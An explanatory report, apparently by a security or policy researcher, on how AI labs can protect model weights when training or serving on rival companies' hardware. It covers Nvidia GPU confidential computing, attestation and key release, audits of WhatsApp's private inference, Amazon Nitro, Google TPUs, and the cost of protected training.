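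Eight GPUs may still be too few. Asad and Grunseid report 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, or about 1.5 terabytes for eight. A model with 2 terabytes of weights would need more than one such machine, and its data would also have to cross an ordinary network. The tenant can encrypt that traffic in software, but according to Nvidia's release notes, the protection rules out GPUDirect RDMA, the usual fast way to send data between GPUs in different machines.

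A protected rack would solve this problem for many models. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink connections between them. Even if each GPU had no more memory than a B200, the rack would hold about 13 terabytes, enough for the trained weights of any model likely to run on it.

Nvidia said in a briefing that the Vera processor's confidential computing makes a rack-wide TEE possible, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. A tenant using the Vera Rubin rack would therefore depend on Nvidia for both the processor and the GPU, whereas a Hopper or Blackwell tenant depends on Nvidia for the GPU and on Intel or AMD for the processor. Nvidia now lists the rack as in full production, but the rack-wide protection is still Nvidia's own claim. The outside studies by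 Gu and colleagues and by Asad and Grunseid cover earlier chips.

### The "Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge" study

The most detailed outside account of how Nvidia's protection works is by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. Nvidia publishes general descriptions of the system but keeps most of the firmware and much of the software secret, so the team had to infer a good deal of the design.

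Researchers used a machine with AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU at a time to a protected virtual machine. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver. For the closed parts, they replaced a standard encryption library with a version that recorded when Nvidia's software called it and which keys it used. They then compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts. Some details remained uncertain because the sources conflict, even on which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report.

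Researchers tested the firewall between the GPU and the host by trying to read every control register (a small store for settings or status) that the host might reach, about 4.2 million locations. Roughly 333,000 of them returned a nonzero value with protection off, but only 1,042 did with it on. The firewall evidently hides nearly everything, but Nvidia hasn't published what most of the remaining registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why the host needs them.

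They also traced six ways information moves between the virtual machine and the GPU, and looked for anything a hostile host could still read or change.

| What moves | What the researchers found exposed |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Unencrypted details about each command, which a host could use to follow the commands and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some |
| Small transfers through the control processor | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
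| Reports of memory errors | A marker that changes with each new error, which they rated a low risk |
| Data that the driver moves automatically between processor and GPU memory | Part of the queue used to set up this work, although signatures should stop altered commands from running |
| Instructions to erase memory | The instructions themselves, which are signed but readable, and unprotected signals that the work is finished |
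| Applications' own data, including weights | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The most serious problem is with commands to the control processor. Nvidia encrypts the contents of each command but not the information that organizes the queue, so a host could read or alter that information. The host could then learn something about the tenant's work or interfere with it. The researchers recommended encrypting the queue information too.

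The timing leak is much smaller. Among 4,394 transfers, those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host might learn something about the pattern of activity from this difference, but it wouldn't reveal a weight.

None of these findings let the researchers read a model's weights. However, the weights travel by the one route they couldn't fully inspect. They saw Nvidia's closed software fetch the copy engines' keys, and inferred from this and the rest of the design that the software encrypts weights on their way to the GPU.

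Asad and Grunseid later obtained some direct evidence on a B200. While they copied 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU back to the virtual machine, they recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption software, which together handled 8.44 gibibytes. Essentially all of the data had therefore crossed the connection encrypted. They did not test the opposite direction, which weights take when a tenant loads a model, but it would be odd for Nvidia to encrypt the results and leave the models unprotected.

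Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. Their paper doesn't mention a reply or attribute any fix to their report. They did notice one improvement in newer drivers, which had two separate keys for the instructions that erase memory, where older drivers had reused a key from another task. The newer drivers used one key to sign the instructions but did not yet use the other, which was apparently intended for encrypting them.

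## How can a customer check a machine it cannot visit?

A customer can check a distant machine through attestation. The machine's processor measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key the host can't use. The customer examines this signed report before sending anything secret. If the report is acceptable, the customer sends the machine the key that decrypts the model weights, a step known as key release. Otherwise, the customer withholds the key, and the host can't read the encrypted weights.

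*RFC 9334*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes the machine that supplies evidence, the verifier that judges it, and the relying party that acts on the result. A tenant can be both verifier and relying party, or it can use an outside verifier, such as Intel's service. It should not let a rival host be the verifier, because the host could then approve its own machines.

### From measurement to key release

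A measurement is a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing one byte of the data produces a different code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that the chip's security processor calculates the measurement while the host loads the tenant's virtual machine. For each page of memory, it combines the previous hash with the page's contents, address and access permissions into a new hash. The final value therefore depends on what the host loaded, where in memory and in what order.

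The measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, Linux kernel, start-up files and kernel settings, as well as the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover files the virtual machine opens later or programs it downloads, so the measured software has to check those itself.

The security processor then signs a report of about 1 kilobyte. AMD builds a secret into each chip during manufacture, and the security processor derives the signing key from this secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware. A different chip, or the same chip with different firmware, has a different key. AMD designed the chips so that no software can read the secret, but researchers have extracted it from some of them.

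A valid report could still be old. To rule this out, the tenant sends a random number, called a nonce, and the virtual machine includes it in a 64-byte field that the signature covers. The virtual machine can use the same field to commit to an encryption key it has just created, so the tenant can encrypt a reply that only this virtual machine can read.

Meta initially left out the random number in a system that runs AI on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have kept its report and connection keys and used them to impersonate the machine indefinitely. Meta now ties every report to a single connection.

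The tenant checks the signature by following a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs a key for each family of processors, and that key signs a certificate for the individual chip. The tenant should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one. It should also check that AMD hasn't revoked any certificate in the chain. The tenant then relies on AMD instead of the host, unless the host designs the chips and issues the certificates itself.

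This shows only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. The tenant must also compare the measurement with the value it expects, which it calculates in advance from its own copy of the software. *AMD SEV-SNP* warns that the two will match only if the tenant can build the software identically every time. Even a date stored inside a program changes the measurement. The tenant also checks that the host hasn't enabled debugging and that the chip's firmware is recent enough, and only then releases the key.

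### Sending a checkpoint to a rented machine

Suppose a tenant wants to continue training a 30-billion-parameter model on a machine with AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs. The checkpoint takes up 420 gigabytes at 14 bytes per parameter, which covers everything in the common training set-up except the gradients. The tenant encrypts the checkpoint, uploads it to the host's storage and keeps the key in a key service on its own premises.

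1. The host starts the tenant's virtual machine, and the security processor measures it.
2. A small program in the virtual machine contacts the key service, which replies with a new random number.
3. The program collects a signed report from each GPU and creates a temporary pair of encryption keys, one public and one private.
4. It asks the security processor for a report that includes a hash of the random number, the public key and the GPU reports.
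5. The key service checks everything, encrypts the checkpoint key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The virtual machine recovers the checkpoint key with its private key, decrypts the 420 gigabytes and resumes training.

Now suppose the host offers a second machine that it hasn't updated. The firmware version numbers here are invented.

| Check | Updated machine | Machine with old firmware |
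|---|---|---|
| Certificates lead back to AMD, and none is revoked | Pass | Pass |
| Signature is valid | Pass | Pass |
| Random number and public key match | Pass | Pass |
| Software measurement matches | Pass | Pass |
| Debugging is off | Pass | Pass |
| Processor firmware is version 27 or later | Pass (27) | Fail (24) |
| All eight GPUs are genuine, current and in protected mode | Pass | Pass |
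| Checkpoint key | Sent | Withheld |

The older machine is genuine and runs exactly the software the tenant wanted, but its firmware may contain a flaw that gives the host access. The tenant withholds the key to the weights and asks for an update. The update gives the chip a new signing key, which needs a new certificate, and AMD can take time to make that available. In the meantime the machine may run the new firmware but sign with the key for the old version, so a strict tenant has to wait for the new certificate.

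Someone who has taken control of the old firmware could also make it report version 27. The tenant should therefore read the version from AMD's certificate, which the firmware can't alter. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's software relied on the version in the report, and Meta changed the software to use the one in the certificate.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system with much the same sequence. Manifold Labs rents out machines whose owners are anonymous and sends each owner an encrypted virtual machine. A program requests the disk key early in start-up, and the virtual machine doesn't finish starting if the measurements are wrong.

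Manifold's system repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes, with a new random number each time, and a machine that fails gets no more work. This limits how long a faulty machine can stay in service, but it can't take back data the machine has already decrypted, so the check before key release matters most for model weights.

### Why check both the processor and the GPU?

The processor's measurement covers the virtual machine but not the GPU. If the tenant checked only the processor, the host could attach a GPU with its protection switched off and read the weights when they arrived. Checking only the GPU would be just as bad, because the weights pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU.

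Nvidia's GPUs produce their own reports, using an identity key that Nvidia builds into each chip. Gu and colleagues trace a chain of five certificates, two stored in the GPU and three supplied with Nvidia's driver. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own and uses an Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others. It also compares the report's 64 records of the GPU's firmware and settings with Nvidia's signed lists of correct values.

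Valid reports from the processor and the GPU don't establish that the two are working together. A host could run the virtual machine with an unprotected GPU and supply a report from a protected one elsewhere. The approved software in the virtual machine therefore collects the GPU's report itself and passes it on under the processor's signature. Manifold's system puts the GPU evidence in the user-data field of Intel's processor report, so the host can't replace one without invalidating the other. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software across a cluster, also starts with the processor and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report.

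Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which the virtual machine checks the GPU during start-up and shuts itself down if the check fails. Meta accepts only the versions of the GPU firmware and switches that it uses in its own data centers, a shorter list than Nvidia's. The user's phone then needs to check only the virtual machine, because the virtual machine's measured software includes the instructions for checking the GPU.

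### The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design

The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic applies these methods to serving a model. It doesn't cover training or the connections between GPUs. It describes a reference design, not a system that Anthropic has in use.

The design has three components: a service that runs the model inside a TEE, a procedure for encrypting the finished model, and an environment for building the protected software. The service's main program is a general-purpose loader. The host can inspect the loader, so it contains no secrets. The tenant encrypts the model's architecture along with its weights. Ordinary programs on the host bring the encrypted model to the loader, which then obtains the key by attestation, much as in the checkpoint example.

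Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep that key. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but the host can access the key, and so could anyone who took over the tenant's cloud account and changed the access rules. A key service on the tenant's own machines avoids both problems. The tenant then has to secure it, connect to it over an outside network and write the attestation checks correctly, which is hard. The key could also stay inside the TEE permanently, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require, but some current TEEs have no lasting storage. Wherever the key is, the tenant can log every use and disconnect the key service when no machine needs to load a model.

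A tenant can examine the loader's source code and still run a program that doesn't match it. If the host builds the program, the tenant can't be sure it doesn't leak weights. The paper's most convincing remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and confirms that the results are identical. Otherwise the parties can analyze the finished program with specialized tools, or use a program that an outside organization has built and vouched for. The paper also recommends keeping third-party code to a minimum and securing the build machines. It cites a 2016 conference talk about build tools that were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

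The paper divides the remaining dangers into systemic risks, which come with the hardware and other components that any such system relies on, and introduced risks, which come from how a company designs and runs its own system.

| | Systemic risks | Introduced risks |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment | Flaws in the isolation of the processor or GPU | Allowing a machine in debug mode to obtain keys |
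| Keys and encryption | A broken encryption method or a stolen attestation key | Loose rules about who can decrypt the model or change the rules |
| Supply and building | Tampering at a chip or software supplier | A compromised build machine |
| Main remedies | Fast updates and a search for unknown flaws | Security reviews and test attacks |

When a company replaces a flawed loader, the key service may still accept the old version. An attacker could start that version, pass every check and use the known flaw to reach the model. To prevent this, the company has to remove the old loader's measurement from its list of accepted measurements.

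Another risk is that someone might copy the encrypted weights and wait for a way to break the encryption. This would matter for a model whose capabilities stay dangerous for years. A commercial rival would gain little, because the model would be old by then.

The paper leaves out training, so its design doesn't protect the weights before the company prepares the model for serving. If the company trains the model outside a TEE, unencrypted copies of the weights already exist by then. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies afterwards or training inside a TEE from the start, but they don't work out how to train inside one.

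### Does approved software keep the weights safe?

A measurement identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is secure. If the tenant approves a program with a security flaw, every machine running it will pass the check. If the program includes closed-source code, the measurement shows only that this code is the supplier's usual version. The measurement also covers the virtual machine only as it started, so it won't reveal an intruder who gets in later.

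In the WhatsApp audit, Trail of Bits found 28 such problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the virtual machine loaded configuration files after the measurement, so a dishonest Meta employee could have used them to run extra code inside a machine that still passed attestation. In another, the measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system, so a malicious hypervisor could have supplied false tables and gained access to protected memory.

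Meta restricted what the configuration files can contain and included the hardware tables in the measurement. Before launch, it fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and explained why it left eight minor ones. According to Trail of Bits, none of the problems came from a basic flaw in TEEs. They were what the 2025 paper calls introduced risks, and a large company with its own security staff had missed them.

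Attestation also doesn't prevent someone with legitimate access from entering the virtual machine. Many companies use Kubernetes, a program that distributes software across a cluster. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a protected virtual machine and read its data. If a rival host manages the cluster for the tenant, that administrator may work for the rival. The paper's system attests the AI application as well as the virtual machine and GPUs, and gives the keys only to the application. It also disables the functions an administrator could use to copy the application's memory.

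### Where is the machine, and who can touch it?

A standard attestation report has no information about the building, its guards or the people with access to the machine, which matters because Intel and AMD don't claim to stop every physical attack. The IETF notes that someone who possesses a device can attack it in ways others can't, so a verifier may want to accept only particular devices in places it considers secure. AMD's reports can include a number that identifies the chip, but this number doesn't show whether the host has moved the machine. AMD also offers cloud companies a type of certificate that omits the number.

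Manifold's system uses the internet address as a simple substitute for location. After a virtual machine's first successful attestation, the key service accepts requests for that machine only from the same address. This makes it harder for an owner to copy the encrypted disk and start it elsewhere. However, an address identifies a network connection, not a building, and a large host controls its own network, so it could use the same address at another site.

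*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a method for customers who rent consumer GPUs that lack confidential computing. The method recognizes an individual chip by small differences in memory timing, and combines this with evidence about the machine's location, including which network its internet address belongs to. It can show that a claimed location is inconsistent with the evidence, which is easier than proving the true location.

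*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal. It addresses the case of an operator who claims to run a protected virtual machine in a well-known cloud but runs it on hardware in its own possession, where it could attempt a physical attack. The processor's report would still be genuine, so the customer could not tell that the machine was outside that cloud.

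One proposed solution adds a second report to the processor's, from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how a machine started. The cloud company issues the TPM's certificate, which confirms that the chip is in one of its data centers. Both reports include measurements of the same start-up process, so the customer can compare the measurements. If the operator takes the TPM report from another machine, they should not match.

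A determined operator might try to make the TPM's report agree with the processor's by starting both machines identically. For customers who rent a whole physical machine, the researchers therefore also lock the key that signs the TPM report to the measured state of the host's software, and include that key's hash in the processor's report. They built a prototype on Google's cloud with Intel processors. AMD's processors can't yet support the method because they don't measure software that loads after the virtual machine starts.

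The proposal assumes that the cloud company won't tamper with the hardware, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh anything it could gain. This is reasonable when the suspect is a middleman renting machines in someone else's data center. It is much less reasonable when the tenant's host is a rival, since the rival would issue the certificate and its own technicians work in the building. Proof of location could still alert that tenant if the host moved the machine to a site with weaker controls, but the tenant would have to trust the host not to certify a TPM at the new site.

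## What changes when the rival also designs the chips?

An attestation report is useful on a rival's machine because another company vouches for the hardware. If the rival designed the hardware, it is vouching for itself. Anthropic rents both kinds of machine. At SpaceX it uses Nvidia's GPUs. At Google and Amazon it also trains and runs models on the hosts' own AI chips, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 blog post by elsiejang1. Google's chips are called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon's main AI chip is Trainium.

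In the Colossus clusters, SpaceX runs the building, but Nvidia designed the GPUs, signs their firmware and issues their certificates. With the protection switched on, SpaceX would need to find a flaw in the chips or get help from a chip maker to pass a tenant's checks with a false report. Nvidia has little reason to help, because it sells to many of SpaceX's competitors.

Google designs the TPU, runs the data centers and develops the competing Gemini models. Quartz (2026) reports that Google designed its latest TPUs in partnership with Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Amazon likewise designs the Trainium chip, runs the data centers and builds its own models.

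| | Nvidia GPU at SpaceX | TPU 8tx at Google | Trainium at Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the AI chip | Nvidia | Google | Amazon |
| Signs the AI chip's firmware | Nvidia | Presumably Google | Presumably Amazon |
| Isolates the virtual machine from the host | An outside chip maker, such as Intel or AMD | AMD | Amazon |
| Runs the building | SpaceX | Google | Amazon |
| Builds competing models | SpaceX | Google | Amazon |

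The TPU 8tx is a new system for confidential computing, which Google announced in November 2026.

### Why a signature proves less

The signature on an attestation report shows that whoever controls the signing key approved the report. The tenant has to rely on the chip's designer to ensure that the key is inside a real chip, that the chip measures its software accurately, and that nobody can reach the chip's memory by another route. A dishonest designer could certify a key that it keeps outside any chip, approve firmware that copies data but reports the expected version, or leave an undocumented way into the memory. The certificates would still lead back to the right root and every measurement would match, so the tenant couldn't rule out any of this by checking the report. There is no public evidence that Google or Amazon has done any of these things.

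Every chip maker poses a version of this problem. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter who objects that a TEE's manufacturer holds the keys and could share access "if compelled or willing". Nvidia could do so too, but it would have to cooperate with SpaceX, which controls the machines but can't get past the protection alone. A host that designs its own chips could get past the protection on its own machines without another company's help.

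The signature still protects the tenant from technicians, administrators and outside intruders, who normally have no access to the keys that sign firmware and certificates. A team acting on an executive's orders could forge a report only with help from chip engineers or the people who guard those keys.

### Amazon's Nitro System

Amazon has published much about how it restricts its own staff. Its Nitro System, introduced in 2017, underlies all modern machines on EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers. Nitro moves storage and networking work from the main processor to separate cards that Amazon designs, leaving only a small hypervisor behind.

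AWS, Amazon's cloud business, claims that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host machine, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, or read customer data on its encrypted drives. An employee maintaining a server, however senior, can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. If Amazon has built the system as it describes, an administrator can't read a customer's weights with the usual maintenance tools.

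The hypervisor can't open a network connection, because it has no networking software. AWS's *Passive communications design* says the hypervisor waits for commands from a separate controller and never starts an exchange. If it tried to, Amazon's systems would treat the attempt as a sign of faulty firmware or a break-in and alert staff.

These restrictions apply to the people who operate the service, but Amazon itself still writes the firmware and the hypervisor and could replace them with versions that allow access. A tenant therefore has to trust the design and also trust Amazon not to change it.

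In late 2022 Amazon engaged NCC Group, a British security firm, to review Nitro's architecture and specific security claims, according to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023). Amazon's statement in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* presents the result as confirming those claims. But a passage from NCC's report, quoted in Liguori's *Amazon Web Services Nitro System gets independent affirmation*, begins with the words "As a matter of design". That qualification is important because a review of this kind can't establish that the firmware on a particular machine follows the design, though it can find a route that the designers overlooked. NCC's review is also now more than three years old.

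Amazon has since produced stronger evidence for one part of Nitro. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. Amazon's engineers formally verified the component, meaning they proved mathematically that it behaves as specified in every possible state, whereas tests cover only the cases tried. The proofs establish that unauthorized parties can't read or change a virtual machine's private data, and rule out several common types of programming error.

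So far the proofs cover the functions that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. They assume that the hardware and the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, work correctly. These are normal assumptions, but a tenant worried about Amazon itself can't rely on the one about hardware, because Amazon offers the component on machines with Graviton5, a processor it also designs.

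### Google's Titanium and Private AI Compute

Google has its own hardware security system, Titanium, which it extended to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium. Titanium is part of Private AI Compute, a service Google announced in November 2025. The service runs Gemini models in Google's data centers for AI features on people's phones, and Google designed it so that nobody but the user, not even Google, can see the user's data.

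Google's technical brief describes an AMD-based TEE that isolates the work from the host. The models run on TPUs, in a "hardened TPU platform" whose privacy and security properties Google calls "comparable to a typical TEE". Google's announcement of *Private AI Compute* presents "one integrated Google tech stack" as an advantage. It may well be one for a phone user who already trusts Google, but a rival would want a second company to vouch for the TPUs.

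NCC Group also reviewed this system. Ten consultants worked a combined 100 days, including 15 on the public summary, according to NCC Group (2025). They examined the overall architecture and the hardened TPU platform, and they read the source code of the server that receives users' requests. They did not examine the AMD-based platform, which was reasonable because outside researchers can buy and study AMD's processors but not Google's TPU platform.

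InfoQ reports that NCC found Google's design met privacy and security guidelines. Outsiders can't easily repeat NCC's review. A month after the launch, perfectforward wrote in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* that Google had not published any of the source code. The service also runs Google's own models, so Google did not have to protect another company's weights from itself.

### Can customers get this protection on TPUs and Trainium?

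Customers can't use confidential computing on the TPUs now generally available. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* states that customers can't attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines. Elsiejang1 had read two blog posts suggesting that Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU, supported confidential computing, but a Google representative at an October 2025 workshop confirmed that TPUs did not. The representative added that Google might put it on its roadmap if there were more demand.

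Google announced the TPU 8tx about a year later, on 9 November 2026. Its intended customers are governments and regulated companies that want to run advanced models on sensitive data, according to *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026). Google's Mark Lohmeyer said it brings hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs "for the first time", as quoted in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026). Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still lists the 8tx as "Coming soon" and recommends it for serving models and for small-scale training, so it isn't meant for training a leading model from scratch.

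The 8tx uses an AMD main processor, although Google uses its own Axion processor with the other TPUs of this generation. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google chose AMD because Google's established confidential computing products run only on AMD and Intel processors. AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says that weights stay encrypted in the main processor's memory and in transit, and that the hardware isolates them while the TPU is working. This isolation sounds like the access control that Nvidia uses on the H100.

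AMD's part in the system improves security for a tenant that competes with Google, because Google can't forge AMD's signature. The signature gives the tenant outside evidence about the virtual machine that first decrypts the weights. The weights then move to a TPU, where the tenant depends on Google again. AMD's processor can check the TPU's certificate, but Google presumably issued that certificate and signed the firmware. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. Before releasing the key, a tenant would need to know who certifies the TPU and whether the tenant can examine its firmware.

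Google also plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centers. Google would then supply the chip but not run the building, much as Nvidia does with SpaceX. A dishonest Google would have to get the weights out of someone else's site. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including leading AI labs, and some already have TPUs in their own buildings.

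Trainium customers probably can't get comparable protection, although the evidence is older. Elsiejang1 wrote in early 2026 that, according to public documentation, Trainium had no memory encryption equivalent to Nvidia's confidential mode. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory either, so it matters more whether the chip can block the host's access and prove that it is doing so. Elsiejang1 reports that Amazon offered attestation of a machine's software before the tenant decrypts its weights, but that Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments, had worked only on the main processor. Amazon may have extended them since, but Saidi's announcement about Graviton5 doesn't mention Trainium.

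Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback for AI chips without their own TEE, in which a protected environment on the main processor controls the connection to the chip. As elsiejang1 points out, they acknowledge that this fallback isn't fully secure and may leak information through side channels, such as how long an operation takes.

A tenant can also avoid relying on the host's own chips by renting Nvidia chips from it. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists confidential machines with H100s and Intel processors. Apple, which competes with Google in phones, appears to have done this when it expanded Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI on users' data, to Google's data centers. Google Cloud (2026) credits Intel and Nvidia with helping to build the platform.

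### What could a tenant verify for itself?

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways for outsiders to check more of a host's work.

| Remedy | What a tenant could verify | What it would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open firmware with reproducible builds | That the approved measurement matches source code anyone can read | That the chip reports its measurement honestly |
| Public log of software versions | That the host hasn't prepared a secret version for one tenant | The same, and that someone examines the logged versions |
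| Independent audit | That an expert has seen the confidential design or code | That the host hasn't changed it since |
| Open root-of-trust design | That the published design has no obvious hidden route to the keys | That the factory built the chip to that design |
| Inspection of the hardware | That the circuit boards match a reference | The inside of the chips |

The tenant's most immediate need is to know what the host's signed code does, and open firmware would let it check. Hosts and their competitors have been slow to provide it. According to perfectforward, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for its private AI service in late 2025. Trail of Bits had warned Meta that changing a single instruction in one program could create a backdoor. A smaller trusted computing base would make such a change easier to find, and perfectforward notes that Google explicitly aimed for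 one.

A public log is most useful against a host that wants to target one tenant. The tenant would refuse to send its key to any machine whose software isn't in the log, so the host would have to publish a malicious version to use it. Researchers could find that version later, even if nobody noticed it at the time.

Both remedies depend on an accurate measurement. If the host designed its chip to report one program while running another, the tenant would be checking the source code of software that the machine wasn't using. Only a change to the hardware can solve this problem. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, would let researchers look for hidden functions in the component that holds the keys. Perfectforward favors this approach but isn't optimistic that companies will adopt it soon.

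Apple does more than most companies to check its hardware. It takes X-ray and optical scans of circuit boards during manufacture, compares them with reference images, and scans a sample again after installation. A neutral inspector who did the same at a rival's data center could find added or replaced parts. Apple also prevents an attacker from steering a particular person's request to a compromised machine. This protects phone users well but does little to protect weights, because every deployed copy of a model contains the same weights and a thief needs only one.

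Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs. This would be more useful to a competitor than the 2023 review, since an outside expert could check the reasoning. The competitor would still need evidence that Amazon had installed the same code on its machines.

### The hosts' reply

Amazon and Google reply that their cloud businesses depend on customers believing that the companies don't look at their work. Liguori, an Amazon vice president, writes that keeping customers' work confidential is "foundational to how we operate". AWS also says it chose to exclude its own staff despite knowing that this would cause architectural and operational difficulties. Lohmeyer similarly argues for Google that customers need confidence that their intellectual property stays private "even from the underlying infrastructure".

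The host has a strong reason not to snoop routinely, because it could lose many other customers if it were caught. The restrictions on staff would also force a thief to write new firmware, get it signed and install it, all of which creates records.

The argument is weaker for a single deliberate theft, approved by leaders who expect it to stay secret. They might decide that a competitor's best model is worth the risk to their cloud business, particularly if they thought the model would determine which company led the industry. Attestation by the host's own chip can't remove this doubt, because the same leaders ultimately control the signing keys.

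A tenant can have both a host that restricts its staff and an independent chip maker. Customers who rent Nvidia GPUs from Amazon, as elsiejang1 points out, can use Nitro's isolation together with Nvidia's protection. Amazon's staff then have no ordinary route to the weights, and executives who conspired to get them would still have to defeat a chip that another company designed and signed.

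## Can a whole training run be protected, and at what cost?

A tenant can protect a training job that fits in one machine with eight Nvidia GPUs. In published tests, the protection reduced training speed by 10 to 32 percent. Training a leading model takes thousands of these machines working together, and nobody appears to have published a test of protected training on more than one. Nvidia has designed protection for a rack of 72 GPUs, but one rack is a tiny part of a large cluster.

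### What training needs beyond serving

During training, each GPU usually works on different text, so the GPUs must combine their gradients after every batch before starting the next. They do this with an all-reduce, in which every GPU contributes a set of numbers and receives the total.

Large models need more exchanges than this. If engineers split each layer across several GPUs, those GPUs perform an all-reduce after every layer. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the model, often on different GPUs. Serving involves some of the same traffic, but only among the GPUs that hold one copy of the model, whereas in a training run every GPU eventually has to wait for all the others.

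| Part of the run | Protection on sale | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between GPUs in one machine | Encrypted links for up to eight Blackwell GPUs | Lower speed |
| Exchange between machines | Encryption in the tenant's own software | No direct route between GPUs, and no published speed |
| Checkpoints | Encryption inside the protected virtual machine | Every machine needs a key |
| Loading training data | Encryption on the way in, as for weights | Every machine needs a key |
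| Debugging | Tools that run inside the virtual machine | Nvidia's main tools for examining the GPU don't work |

Protection within a single machine is already available as a product. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, from July 2026, lists support for encrypted connections between all the GPUs in a machine with eight B200s or eight B300s, a newer Blackwell model. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its container software add that all the GPUs must belong to a single protected virtual machine. A larger job therefore needs many protected virtual machines, and the tenant has to check each one and encrypt the traffic between them.

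That traffic is the hardest part, because protected GPUs can't use the usual direct route between machines. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data must go from the GPU to its machine's processor, across the network to the other machine's processor, and then to the other GPU, with an encrypted bounce buffer at each end. They measured about 10 gigabytes per second between a processor and a protected GPU. Using more processor cores didn't help, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on only one core.

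They did not test two machines together, but their figures allow a rough estimate. One of their models has 41 billion parameters, so each of eight GPUs holds about 10 gigabytes of gradients. In a common form of all-reduce across many machines, each GPU would send about 20 gigabytes and receive the same amount. At 10 gigabytes per second, this would take about 2 seconds in each direction, compared with 15.8 seconds for a protected training step of that model. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending gradients while the GPUs are still calculating. A cluster would probably lose noticeably more speed than one machine does, but the loss might be tolerable for a model of this kind. A model that exchanges data between machines after every layer would lose much more.

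A standard called the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) could restore the direct route. It would let a protected virtual machine accept a network card as well as a GPU into its protected environment, and the hardware would encrypt the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid describe this as a future direction because their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

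Checkpoints are much easier to protect. The virtual machine can copy the checkpoint out of the GPUs, encrypt it with the tenant's key and write it to the host's storage. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the 41-billion-parameter model is 574 gigabytes, or about 72 gigabytes per GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured speeds of 3.5 to about 10 gigabytes per second on the connection, so the copy would take between 7 and 21 seconds. A company that saved a checkpoint every hour would lose well under 1 percent of its training time to copying.

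Loading training data affects speed even less, at least for text. A million tokens (the short pieces into which software divides text) take up about 4 megabytes, which cross the encrypted connection in a fraction of a second. The tenant can keep the data encrypted in the host's storage and release the key the same way as for weights.

### Finding faults without seeing inside

When a training run fails or slows down, engineers normally investigate with profilers, which record what each GPU is doing and how long it takes. According to Nvidia's operations guide, its firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid could still start Nsight, but its GPU tracing turned off automatically. The GPU's ordinary timers were also unreliable and sometimes reported negative durations. Nvidia restricts both tracing and timing to prevent leaks.

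Some training and serving software uses those timers to choose the fastest version of each calculation, so it can pick a slower one in protected mode. Nvidia avoided this in serving software by using a different clock on the GPU, as did Asad and Grunseid. Engineers can also trace the software inside the virtual machine, though this gives them much less detail.

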